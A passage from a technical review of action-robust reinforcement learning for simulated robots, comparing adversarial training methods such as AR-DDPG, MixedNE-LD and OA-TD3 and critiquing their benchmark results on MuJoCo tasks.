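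Another difficulty is that $N$ affects the amount of training as well as the balance between the players. In the pseudocode, the agent and the critic each get $N$ updates per robot step. Ordinary DDPG usually makes one, so at $N=10$ they train ten times as much on the same amount of experience. If the baseline also made one update per step, part of the robust agents' advantage could come from the extra training. A comparison with a non-robust DDPG agent given ten or twenty updates per step would have settled the question.

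### The same settings on other robots

Tessler and colleagues then applied the chosen settings, without further tuning, to other MuJoCo tasks. They tested the agents against abrupt forces and against errors in the model, such as a changed mass. In most tasks, both kinds of robust agent beat the baseline under disturbance, and most also did so without disturbance.

These tasks are better evidence than Hopper. The Hopper settings were chosen because they scored best on Hopper with changed masses, so that choice partly explains a good Hopper result.

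The results don't neatly fit the paper's suggestion that the PR-MDP would suit sudden pushes and the NR-MDP a wrong mass. The PR-MDP did better than the NR-MDP on Hopper, where the tuning had been for changed masses, and which formulation did better varied from task to task. The type of fault expected is evidently not a reliable guide by itself for choosing between them.

The paper shows the robust agents' results only in plots, but it gives the baseline's average rewards as numbers for three tasks. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest results among the disturbed conditions.

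| Task | Baseline, undisturbed | Baseline, best disturbed | Baseline, worst disturbed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 1147 | 1187 | 497 |
| Walker2d | 550 | 692 | 299 |
| Humanoid | 179 | 235 | 172 |

The baseline was fragile on two of the robots, losing 57% of its reward on Hopper and 46% on Walker2d in the worst condition. Robust training therefore had room to help on both.

But the baseline was also weak to begin with. Standard TD3 agents usually score several thousand on both Hopper and Walker2d. Humanoid gives 5 points for every step the robot stays up, so a reward of 179 means it fell after roughly 35 of a possible 1000 steps. A robot that falls that early has little performance to lose, which explains why disturbances hardly affected the Humanoid score.

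On all three tasks, the baseline did better in at least one disturbed condition than in the one it had trained for. Selection explains some of this, since the best of several noisy averages tends to be high by chance. But the walker improved by 26% when its body was altered, so it probably hadn't learned to walk well with the original body.

With such weak baselines, many changes to training besides adding an adversary could have produced the nominal gain, which Tessler and colleagues reported in their abstract and took as a sign of implicit regularisation. In 2025, Nie and colleagues measured a nominal reward of only 705 on Ant for the action-robust method, while TD3 usually earns several thousand on that task too.

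### The failure on InvertedPendulum

On InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, both kinds of robust agent did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit this task. They also suggest that the adversary may be too strong, because a large $\alpha$ can make it impossible to keep the pole up, and an agent that always fails has little to learn from.

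The second explanation is plausible for a balancing task, because the episode ends once the pole tips too far, whereas a jumper that loses one step of thrust can make up for it on the next jump. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary in the PR-MDP takes over two steps in a row about ten times in 1000 steps, and the agent has to recover every time.

Later evidence suggests that the task is solvable at this strength, at least in the NR-MDP. In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues trained agents on InvertedPendulum with the same $\alpha=0.1$ but added random noise to the updates of the actors' parameters. These agents did better than ones trained with ordinary gradient steps, even though the exploration noise was tuned separately for each method and task. This points to a third explanation, that gradient training got stuck even though a good solution existed. A weaker adversary might still have made the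 problem easier to learn.

### Training the adversary more than the agent

Tessler and colleagues ran two further experiments to examine why AR-DDPG works. In one, they reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary made several updates for each update of the agent. They treat the usual ratio as approximating $\min_{\bar\pi}\max_\pi$ and the reversed one as approximating $\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}$. They expected no change in the PR-MDP, where the two values are equal, and worse performance in the NR-MDP with deterministic policies, where the max-min value can be lower.

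The PR-MDP result matched the expectation, with a slight improvement over the usual ratio. Contrary to expectation, NR-MDP performance improved at one agent update per ten adversary updates, which the paper calls surprising.

Strong duality concerns the reward the agent earns while the adversary is acting, whereas the tests measured its reward on a robot of a different mass with no adversary. A lower value in the training game doesn't imply a lower test score, so the result is surprising only if the two quantities are treated as the same.

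There is even reason to expect the reversed ratio to help. An adversary that learns quickly has time to find the worst reply to each version of the agent, so the agent's updates raise its robust value. If the agent learns quickly instead, it finds a good reply to one particular adversary, which may be fragile, as in the squared-reward game. The risk is that a fast adversary stops the agent from learning at all, but the Hopper agents evidently avoided this.

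### Exploration or objective?

The other experiment kept the robust critic targets and gradients but let the agent act alone while collecting data. The benefit should have remained if it came from the robust objective, and disappeared if it came from the unusual states and actions that the adversary causes. This also matters in practice, because nobody wants to execute an adversary's commands on a real robot just to train it.

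For the NR-MDP, leaving the adversary out of data collection improved the results significantly, so exploration by the adversary can't explain the gain in this formulation. If these runs also kept the chosen setting of no exploration noise, the agent collected data with no deliberate exploration. The gain must then come from the objective or from something else the method changes, such as the number of updates.

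The objective could help by reducing the critic's overestimation. DDPG trains its actor to choose actions with high estimated values, including actions whose values the critic overestimates, and these errors carry into later targets. The NR-MDP target uses the actor's action after the adversary has shifted it towards a lower estimated value. This would counteract overestimation, much as TD3's second critic does. The 2019 experiments didn't measure the critic's errors, so this remains a conjecture.

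The undisturbed data was also better because, at test time, the robot executes the agent's own action. If the adversary interferes during training, the robot executes a blend of the agent's and the adversary's actions, and the critic has to estimate the value of the unblended action. Nie and colleagues argue more generally that disturbing the environment during training can improve robustness but is unstable and may reduce sample efficiency and performance.

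For the PR-MDP, by contrast, performance fell when the adversary didn't act. The PR-MDP's gain may come from exploration, but the result fits equally well with the adversary's actions giving the critic data it would otherwise lack. The PR-MDP target includes the value of the adversary's action, which may be at the opposite end of the torque range from the agent's. If the robot never executes that action, the critic has no data about it and has to extrapolate. The adversary is trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated value, which may reflect an error rather than a real danger, and a tenth of that error goes into every target.

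This problem affects the NR-MDP much less. With $\alpha=0.1$ and torques between −1 and 1, the blended action is never more than 0.2 from the agent's own, so the critic has data on nearby actions. The tabular Q(κ) agents could also prepare for attacks without experiencing them, because their random exploration tried every action in every state.

The 2019 paper omits two tests that would help explain the PR-MDP's gain. One would distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the takeovers in the data but training the agent and critic on the ordinary objective. If the gain remained, exploration would be enough to produce it. The other would replace the adversary's actions with random ones at the same rate to show whether the takeovers have to be adversarial.

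## Later deep algorithms: sampled policies and critics that search for the worst noise

AR-DDPG, the 2019 method, has two weaknesses. Gradient steps on two networks can converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. To address this, Kamalaruban and colleagues added noise to the gradient steps in 2020. The critic also relies on an adversary network that may not have found the worst action. In 2025, Nie and colleagues removed that network and used the critic to search for the worst perturbation.

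### A distribution over networks

In an NR-MDP, the agent may have to randomise to do its best, but AR-DDPG learns one deterministic policy. MixedNE-LD (mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics), the algorithm of Kamalaruban and colleagues, starts from a different problem. The agent draws its network parameters $\theta$ from a distribution $p$, the adversary draws its parameters $\phi$ from a distribution $q$, and the players compete over the distributions:

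$$\max_p\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \phi\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\phi)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. Each network is deterministic, but the draw makes the agent unpredictable. In the squared-reward game, $p$ could give equal probability to a network that outputs 1 and one that outputs −1, which guarantees 0.81 instead of 0.64.

No computer can store an arbitrary distribution over neural networks, but it can draw samples from one. Langevin dynamics does this by adding random noise to gradient ascent:

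$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the noise level and $\xi_k$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The gradient pulls the parameters uphill while the noise pushes them in every direction. With small steps and a fixed opponent, the parameters eventually visit each region with a frequency proportional to $\exp(J/\sigma^2)$. A small $\sigma$ keeps them near the highest peaks, and a large one lets them wander.

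### One round of MixedNE-LD

The robot version keeps the critic, replay buffer and slow copies of AR-DDPG. Each training round has four steps:

1. Start a chain of parameters for each player at its current values.
2. Repeat $K$ times: draw a batch from the buffer, update the critic, move the agent's chain one noisy step uphill and move the adversary's chain one noisy step downhill. Each player's gradient uses the opponent's parameters from the start of the round.
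3. Keep a running average of each chain, with a weight of 0.9 on the newest value.
4. Move each player 90% of the way from its old parameters to this average.

Replacing the distribution with the average saves a lot of memory but loses the randomness. The algorithm returns the last pair of parameters, so the agent is again a single deterministic policy, which can guarantee no more than 0.64 in the squared-reward game. Averaging could even do harm in that game, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0, the agent's worst possible command.

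Kamalaruban and colleagues say they want steadier training, not a better kind of solution. They leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a more meaningful goal than a pure one.

The noise schedule supports the same conclusion. The noise level halves about every 14,000 rounds. $K$ starts at 1 and rises to 2 after about 69,000 rounds, when the noise has fallen to 1/32 of its initial level. By the time $K$ reaches its maximum of 15, after about 271,000 rounds, the noise is roughly a millionth of its initial level. Late in a long run, the algorithm is therefore doing ordinary gradient training with averaging, and the noise can matter only early on.

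### A trap for gradient play

The case for noise rests on the small game mentioned earlier, in which the agent chooses $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, both between −2 and 2, and the payoff is

$$f(x,y)=x^2y^2-xy.$$

The pair $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium with value 0, since either player can hold the payoff at 0 by choosing 0. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=y\,(2xy-1),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=x\,(2xy-1),$$

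and both vanish wherever $xy=0.5$. On this curve the payoff is −0.25. The adversary is playing its best reply, but the agent is at the bottom of a valley, where any change of $x$ would raise the payoff. A gradient method can't see this because the floor of the valley is flat.

Suppose both players start at 1, where the payoff is 0. The agent follows its slope upwards and the adversary follows its own downwards. In the limit of very small steps, the agent's move adds to $x^2$ what the adversary's removes from $y^2$, so $x^2+y^2$ stays constant and the pair moves along a circle. It stops at about $(1.37,\,0.37)$, where $xy=0.5$ and both slopes are zero. Training has lowered the agent's payoff from 0 to −0.25, although the agent could earn about 1.27 by switching to $x=-2$.

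Kamalaruban and colleagues add that gradient play from other starts either gets trapped or converges to the equilibrium, but the constant $x^2+y^2$ in their proof rules out convergence in the small-step limit. In that limit, a pair that starts within a distance of 1 from $(0,0)$ circles it forever. Newton's method, which divides each slope by the exact curvature, doesn't help either, because it keeps the product $xy$ at its starting value.

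If the sign of the payoff is reversed, the adversary gets stuck instead. Training then settles at a payoff of 0.25, which looks good for the agent, but a better adversary could reduce it to 0.

Now add noise with $\sigma=1$ to players standing on the curve. The first step is pure noise, because the slopes are zero. The second step combines noise with the slopes at the new point, and the expected product after both is

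$$\mathbb{E}[x_3y_3]=x_1y_1-4\eta^2\big(\eta(x_1^2+y_1^2)+14\eta^2\big).$$

At $\eta=0.1$ and the stopping point above, the product falls from 0.5 to 0.486 on average. Over the same two steps, the expected squared distance from $(0,0)$, $x^2+y^2$, rises by at least 0.8 (ignoring the limits at −2 and 2), although the paper describes the smaller product as a smaller distance to the equilibrium. The theorem shows that noise moves the players off the curve, but not where they go next.

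In the simulations of this game, MixedNE-LD escaped after a few rounds while the gradient methods stayed trapped. However, those runs used a noise level of 0.01, at which the formula's drop is less than a millionth. Most of the escape probably came from the inner loop, which had 50 steps per round. While the adversary's choice is frozen, the agent's valley floor is unstable, and each step enlarges any displacement. At $x=y\approx0.71$ the displacement grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold over 50 steps. The gradient methods had no inner loop, so the simulations don't separate its effect from that of the noise.

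### Eight robots at α = 0.1

In their main 2020 experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues trained agents in the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, the strength that had worked best on Hopper the year before. They used eight MuJoCo tasks: Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher, Humanoid and InvertedPendulum. Every method got 500,000 time steps and five random seeds per task, and all networks had two layers of 64 units.

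The two competing methods were AR-DDPG's gradient play and Extra-Adam, which takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and uses it for the real step. The tests changed the robot's mass or the friction, without an adversary. Further tests combined these changes with disturbances of varying frequency.

MixedNE-LD was more robust than both competing methods to changes in mass and friction. It also did well on InvertedPendulum, the balancing task on which AR-DDPG had performed worse than its non-robust baseline. The paper plots the rewards as curves, which show the direction of the advantage more clearly than its size.

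Two features of the design favoured MixedNE-LD. It has one more noise setting than its rivals, so the search for the best exploration settings covered 24 combinations for it and six for each of the others. The best of 24 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of six, even when the methods are equally good. The inner loop also gives the networks more training. If there is one round per time step, the schedule for $K$ adds up to about 4.7 million updates, compared with 500,000 for gradient play.

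### The same noise without an adversary

In a second experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues remove the difference in computation by setting $\alpha=0$ and $K=1$, which leaves ordinary DDPG with noise in the actor's updates. Though trained without an adversary, this agent performed as well as or better than agents trained on the robust objective with gradient play when tested on robots with changed mass and friction. They recommend this version in practice because it needs no more computation than DDPG.

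This result is awkward for action robustness, because the simplest explanation is that much of the benefit came from the noise and not from the game. The likely mechanism is that Langevin sampling favours broad peaks. The earlier example of regularisation had one peak with height 1 that falls off as $50d^2$ and another with height 0.9 that falls off as $5d^2$. If $d$ is now a distance in parameter space and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the lower, broader peak receives 1.16 times as much probability as the higher one. If the peaks have the same shapes in ten parameters instead of one, the ratio is about 37,000. A policy on a broad peak still works when its parameters are slightly wrong, and may also work when the robot is slightly different.

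The tests behind this comparison changed the robot but did not include a search for the worst adversary. They therefore provide little evidence about robust value, which training without an adversary does not explicitly maximise.

The method also worked with TD3, in tests with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The resulting agents were more robust than agents trained with SAC, a standard method that rewards randomness in the agent's actions, on every task except Walker2d.

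### Does noisy play converge?

Langevin dynamics has a solid theory for one player. The main question for two players who learn at once was whether the process always converges, and mathematicians answered it only in 2026. The setting comes from *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020), in which each player keeps a large population of strategies and every member takes noisy gradient steps against the opponent's whole population. If the process converges, it reaches the unique equilibrium of the game with a bonus for randomness.

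It doesn't. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, constructed a counterexample with the payoff

$$c\,xy-g(x)+g(y),\qquad g(z)=\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac{z^4}{12},$$

in which one player lowers the payoff through $x$ and the other raises it through $y$. Without noise, the players chase each other around a loop that stays between 1.7 and 2.4 from the origin, and a lap takes a time of about $2\pi/c$. When $c$ is large and the noise small, two populations that start near the loop follow it forever.

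Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* that populations that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it exponentially fast. With a finite population of $N$ strategies, the players stay near the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with $N$. Earlier work, which Seo and colleagues review, obtains convergence from more distant starts by changing the process, for example by letting one player learn much faster than the other.

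MixedNE-LD keeps one strategy per player instead of a population, and its noise shrinks almost to zero, so neither theorem applies to it directly. But the counterexample shows that noise alone is not always enough to stop two players from cycling through responses to each other.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, put the randomness in the adversary's actions instead of its parameters. Their adversary chooses action $b$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-Q(s,b)/\tau)$. If two of the adversary's actions are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, the adversary picks the more harmful one 55% of the time at $\tau=10$ and 88% of the time at $\tau=1$. Training starts with a very high $\tau$, so the agent first learns the task against a random opponent. The algorithm then lowers $\tau$ at a pace that depends on the agent's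 progress. Reddi and colleagues compared their method with MixedNE-LD, among others, and report better performance and robustness on several MuJoCo tasks.

### A critic that assumes the worst noise

Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration (OA-PI), which Nie and colleagues published in July 2025, has no second player to train. It is built for the additive adversary, which can shift each component of an action by at most $\varepsilon$. The method learns a critic $Q_{\text{adv}}$ whose target already includes the worst shift:

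$$(\widetilde T^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ is the value of executing exactly $a$ now and facing the worst noise at every later step. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and the reward is 1. The agent would command 0.5 in the next state, so the noise can shift the executed action to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If the critic's value is 10 at 0.5 and its lowest value in that range is 6, the ordinary target is $1+0.99\times10=10.90$ and the robust target is $1+0.99\times6=6.94$.

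Two theorems support the method. The first is that $\widetilde T^\pi$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. As in the PR-MDP, taking a minimum doesn't magnify the difference between two critics, and the discount shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single function, the policy's Q-function against its worst adversary.

The second theorem concerns improvement. Let the new policy maximise, in every state, the value that remains after the worst perturbation:

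$$\pi'\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)\big].$$

Using $\pi'$ for one step and the old policy afterwards then gives at least the old robust value. The same holds for two steps, three steps and so on, so the robust value of $\pi'$ is nowhere lower than that of the old policy. (The further proof that repeated rounds reach the best policy contains the order-of-moves error described earlier.)

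### Two critics and one actor

The practical versions, OA-TD3 and OA-PPO, don't maximise robust value alone. In OA-TD3, the actor $\mu$ maximises a mixture of an ordinary critic and the robust one:

$$\omega\,Q(s,\mu(s))+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\mu(s)+\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation found. If one action is worth 10 undisturbed and 4 under attack, and another is worth 8 and 7, the agent prefers the second as long as $\omega$ is below 0.6. Nie and colleagues tuned $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. The improvement theorem covers only $\omega=0$, so it doesn't guarantee that the robust value rises with these updates.

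The two critics may pull the actor's parameters in opposing directions. Write $g$ for the gradient from the ordinary critic and $h$ for the one from the robust critic. When $g\cdot h<0$, OA-TD3 removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h,\qquad h'=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

Take $g=(1,0)$, $h=(-1,1)$ and $\omega=0.5$. The plain average is $(0,0.5)$, which makes no progress on the ordinary objective. The projections are $g'=(0.5,0.5)$ and $h'=(0,1)$, and their average $(0.25,0.75)$ improves both objectives. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, however, both projections are zero and the actor stops, whatever $\omega$ is. The final compromise can therefore depend on where training began as well as on $\omega$.

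OA-PPO has no projection and replaces PPO's advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) with $\omega$ times the advantage plus $1-\omega$ times $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*)$. Advantages average about zero, while Q-values can be in the hundreds, so the second term could dominate at any of the tuned weights unless the code rescales it.

### Results under five attacks

Nie and colleagues tested every trained policy in five conditions: no noise, uniformly random noise, random noise of the largest permitted size in every motor, and the greedy and far-sighted attacks described earlier. The far-sighted attack trains its own robust critic against each policy. The main comparison is with agents trained under random noise, the usual defence that takes little compute. "Ordinary-critic PPO" is OA-PPO with a standard critic in place of $Q_{\text{adv}}$. Each figure averages at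 least ten seeds, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for Walker2d.

| Method | No noise | Random | Largest random | Greedy | Far-sighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Walker2d* | | | | | |
| PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Noise-trained PPO | 4366 | 4393 | 4179 | 2621 | 899 |
| Ordinary-critic PPO | 3993 | 3822 | 3596 | 2501 | 1415 |
| OA-PPO | 4705 | 4650 | 4538 | 3291 | 1936 |
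| *Ant* | | | | | |
| TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 3435 | 719 |
| Noise-trained TD3 | 5330 | 4766 | 4360 | 3283 | 2130 |
| OA-TD3 | 6228 | 5793 | 5201 | 4928 | 2853 |

The OA method had the highest average in every column for every task in the paper's two main tables, but not all of its leads are clear. On Walker2d under the far-sighted attack, OA-PPO's lead of 521 over the best baseline is about one standard error of the difference. On Hopper, OA-PPO scored 2575 against 1852, a lead of more than three standard errors. OA-TD3's lead over plain TD3 on Ant is similarly clear, but its lead over noise-trained TD3 is only a little more than one standard error.

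The comparison with the ordinary critic isolates the effect of using a critic that accounts for later attacks. On all three tasks in the PPO table, the agent did better under the far-sighted attack with this critic than with the ordinary one.

For TD3, the projection turns out to matter as much as the critic. The table shows the reward under the far-sighted attack.

| Task | TD3 | Noise-trained | OA-TD3, no projection | OA-TD3 |
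|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 719 | 2130 | 2127 | 2853 |
| Walker2d | 740 | 1064 | 1068 | 1172 |
| Hopper | 621 | 778 | 812 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 2941 | 2902 | 2954 | 3228 |

Without the projection, the method did about as well as training with random noise but took much more computation. The robust critic evidently contains useful information, but it improves the actor only if the two gradients don't cancel.

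A higher score under attack can also come from a higher undisturbed score rather than a smaller loss. On Ant, OA-TD3 lost 54% of its undisturbed reward under the far-sighted attack, while TD3 lost 87%. On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 lost 73% and TD3 lost 70%, so OA-TD3 scored higher under attack only because it ran faster without the attack.

In tests without disturbances, OA-TD3 earned 12 to 24% more reward than TD3 on the four tasks. Weak baselines cast doubt on the similar finding of 2019, but they can't explain this one because these TD3 agents were competent. Tuning $\varepsilon$ and $\omega$ for each task may explain part of the gain. On HalfCheetah, random noise during training alone produced more than half of the gain.

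Agents trained at $\varepsilon=0.2$ on Walker2d also faced attacks of other strengths. Against the far-sighted attack at $\varepsilon=0.1$, OA-TD3 earned 4099 and TD3 earned 2492. At 0.2 the scores were 1172 and 740, and at 0.4 they were 351 and 95. OA-TD3 thus kept 87% of its reward at half the training strength but only a quarter at full strength. Designers may need to train against larger perturbations than they expect, although in other Walker2d tests, agents trained at 0.20 to 0.25 did best against attacks of 0.2.

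In a simple maze, a ball has to reach a goal without getting caught on the walls. TD3 learned a path close to the walls, where a small push can cause a collision, while OA-TD3 learned to stay farther away from them.

### How good is the search for the worst noise?

All of this depends on finding $\delta^*$, and the theorems assume an exact minimum. OA-TD3 and OA-PPO use projected gradient descent instead:

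$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\delta-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta Q_{\text{adv}}),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big),$$

repeated $K=15$ to 20 times. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would find the most helpful noise.) Each component moves by $\varepsilon/K$ per step, so in total it can travel no further than $\varepsilon$. A search that starts at zero can reach the limit on one side only if it never changes direction.

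This is a problem because the actor learns to choose actions near the peaks of its critics' values. Near a peak the slope is almost zero, and its sign may reflect a small estimation error. Suppose the value falls from 10 to 9 when the noise is −0.2 and to 3 when it is +0.2. If the first step is in the negative direction, every later step is too, and the search returns 9 instead of 3.

Such an error makes the robust critic too optimistic, and it builds up over time. If the search overestimates the minimum by $e$ in every state, the critic overestimates the robust value by $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99e$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

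Errors in the critic have the opposite effect, since a search for low values finds actions that the critic underrates. OA-TD3 is prone to this because the agent acts alone while collecting data. Its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per motor. On Walker2d, which has six motors, perturbing every motor by the maximum of $\varepsilon=0.2$ moves the action about twice as far as typical exploration noise does, so the critic has little recent data there and has to extrapolate. Nobody has reported which of the two errors is larger.

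The evaluation has the same limitation. The far-sighted attack takes 30 gradient steps on a learned critic, so the scores under it are upper estimates of robust value. The agents also trained against the same kind of search, and an agent can learn to defeat one search without becoming safe from others. The attack does find harmful noise, since it hurt the OA agents far more than random noise of the largest size did. An independent check would be to evaluate every combination of extreme perturbations. There are only 64 of these on Walker2d and 256 on Ant. The worst noise need not lie at the extremes, but Kim and Shibuya's 2026 method for the NR-MDP relies on searching them.

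The search is also slow. For the same number of time steps on Walker2d, TD3 trained in 1.87 hours and OA-TD3 in 5.41. OA-TD3 needed about half a million steps to match TD3's undisturbed reward, but this took 2.70 hours. OA-PPO matched PPO on Walker2d in slightly less time (1.48 hours against PPO's 1.60) but took longer on Ant.

### Other approaches since 2025

Ayabe and colleagues avoid the inner search by computing harmful motor faults in advance. They first used a fixed schedule that linearly increased the fraction of episodes with a fault, but this hurt nominal performance. Adjusting the fraction according to the agent's recent scores hurt it less. Their buffer stores the commanded action with the outcome of the faulty action, so the critic learns the value of a command with the fault included. AR-DDPG stores the executed action instead.

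*RobustVLA* (2025) applies worst-case action noise to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn by imitation, so the method looks for the noise that most increases the error in copying the demonstrated action, which may not be the noise that does the most damage to the task. For models that divide each movement into numbered bins, the noise can shift an action only to a neighbouring bin.

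Other recent work keeps the learned adversary and tries to make the critics more reliable. *UACER* (2025) trains an ensemble of critics against an adversary that applies outside forces, and caps the force separately for each task to keep the agent's policy from collapsing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that two critics can assign very different values to the same action under adversarial perturbations, and adds a penalty on the difference. OA-TD3 has two ordinary critics but only one robust critic, so it has no second worst-case estimate that could reveal an error in the first.

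## How the reported gains fare in later comparisons

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues reported that action-robust training usually improved nominal performance as well as robustness. In the most direct later check, in 2025, Nie and colleagues trained both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP methods to compare with their own. With no interference, ordinary TD3 agents earned more reward than the action-robust agents on all four MuJoCo tasks.

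### The 2025 scores against TD3

Nie and colleagues used at least ten random seeds per method. For each task and test, they report only the better of the PR-MDP and NR-MDP results. The table gives that score and, in brackets, the percentage it represents of TD3's score in the same test.

| Task | No noise | Random noise | Largest random noise | Greedy attack | Far-sighted attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
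| Ant | 705 (13%) | 439 (8%) | 411 (9%) | 184 (5%) | 56 (8%) |
| HalfCheetah | 1461 (15%) | 1390 (15%) | 1357 (18%) | 1323 (22%) | 676 (23%) |
| Walker2d | 2616 (66%) | 2571 (66%) | 2467 (69%) | 2389 (123%) | 1070 (145%) |
| Hopper | 2865 (91%) | 2830 (132%) | 2791 (131%) | 2381 (215%) | 806 (130%) |

The nominal loss is very large on Ant and HalfCheetah and about two standard errors on Walker2d, but on Hopper it could easily be due to chance. Reporting only the better of two results also slightly favours the action-robust methods.

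The only clear gain under attack is on Hopper, where the action-robust agents earned more than twice as much reward as TD3 under the greedy attack, a lead of over five standard errors. Their lead on Walker2d under the same attack (2389 against 1938) is less than one standard error, and their leads under the far-sighted attack are about one standard error.

Under the greedy attack, TD3 earned more than four times as much reward as the HalfCheetah agents, even though it lost 39% of its reward and they lost 9%. The percentage lost is therefore a poor measure of robustness on its own.

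### Why the nominal gain may have disappeared

The two studies used different baselines. On Hopper and Walker2d, the 2025 action-robust agents scored more than twice as much as the 2019 DDPG baseline. The comparison is rough because training lengths and simulator versions may differ, but it shows that an agent can score well above the 2019 DDPG baseline and still below TD3. Nie and colleagues don't say whether their action-robust agents used DDPG or TD3 as the underlying learner, and they include no DDPG agent trained without an adversary. If the learner was DDPG, part of the deficit comes from the learner rather than the adversary. Fujimoto and colleagues found in 2018 that DDPG does far worse than TD3 on Ant.

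The settings are another likely cause. Nie and colleagues used the values Tessler and colleagues recommended in 2019, which had been chosen on Hopper. The action-robust agents also came closest to TD3 on Hopper, as one would expect if the settings don't transfer well to other tasks. The number of motors doesn't explain the pattern, since HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six. Nie and colleagues tuned two settings of their own method for each task, which put the baseline at a disadvantage.

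Adversary strength explains less. At the recommended $\alpha=0.1$, an NR-MDP adversary contributes at most 0.1 to each motor command, whereas the tests added up to 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other robots. The agents therefore faced stronger noise than they had trained for, and none of the tests replaced whole actions, the kind of interference PR-MDP training prepares agents for. These differences could explain disappointing results under attack, but they can't easily explain low scores without interference, because a weaker adversary normally makes a task easier to learn.

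That leaves the possibility that a competitor's implementation simply worked badly. An earlier benchmark gives some reason to think so.

### An NR-MDP agent built on TD3

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods, including NR-MDP training, all built on TD3 with the same network sizes, five million training steps and ten seeds. The software component for NR-MDP training has "probabilistic" in its name, but it blends the agent's and adversary's actions at every step. The paper doesn't state the adversary's strength, and its mixing formula puts $\alpha$ on the agent's action instead of the adversary's.

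The NR-MDP agents scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah, 5580 on Ant, 5170 on Walker2d and 3140 on Hopper while their own adversaries interfered. They therefore learned HalfCheetah and Ant, the two tasks on which the 2025 agents failed. The NR-MDP agents trained for five times as many steps, and their adversaries may have been weak. Even so, the learner, the settings or the training time now seem more likely to explain the 2025 failure than the robust objective.

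The benchmark's main test varies three properties of each robot, such as friction and the masses of two body parts, and runs the agent on a grid of combinations. The table shows the average result over the grid and the result for the worst combination. The benchmark gives no score for these agents on the standard robot without an adversary, so it doesn't settle the 2019 claim about nominal performance.

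| Task | NR-MDP, average | TD3, average | NR-MDP, worst | TD3, worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 4198 | 2600 | −745 | −124 |
| HalfCheetah | 1389 | 2351 | −819 | −546 |
| Hopper | 340 | 733 | 6 | 69 |
| Walker2d | 1501 | 2965 | 16 | 114 |
| HumanoidStandup | 92,972 | 100,533 | 48,318 | 64,577 |

TD3 did better in the worst case on all five tasks and on average on four. The exception is Ant, where the NR-MDP agents earned 61% more on average. (The paper's normalised scores imply a smaller gain, to about 3900.)

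These changes go far beyond what a small action adversary can imitate. The mass of Ant's torso ranges up to nine times its normal value, and that of one front leg part up to 75 times. For a sliding point mass, an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ can imitate a mass increase of only 25%. The ranges come from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, where Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) point out that Hopper's range excludes the standard robot. The standard torso has a mass of 3.53, but the test covers only 0.1 to 3.0, so every test robot has a lighter torso than the one used in training. The NR-MDP covers lighter robots only in part.

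The theory gives no guarantee for changes this large, so the results don't contradict it. But TD3 had no guarantee either, and it usually did better. One possible reason is that NR-MDP agents learn to compensate for an adversary that is absent in the test. Suppose the best torque is 0.5 and the adversary always plays −1 with $\alpha=0.1$. The agent must then command about 0.67, since $0.9\times0.67-0.1\approx0.5$. Without the adversary, the robot executes 0.67, which is too much.

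Tanabe and colleagues noted earlier reports that a DDPG method for the noisy formulation, trained with Langevin dynamics, sometimes had a lower worst-case score than non-robust baselines. They didn't run either action-robust method themselves.

### A stronger adversary and less training

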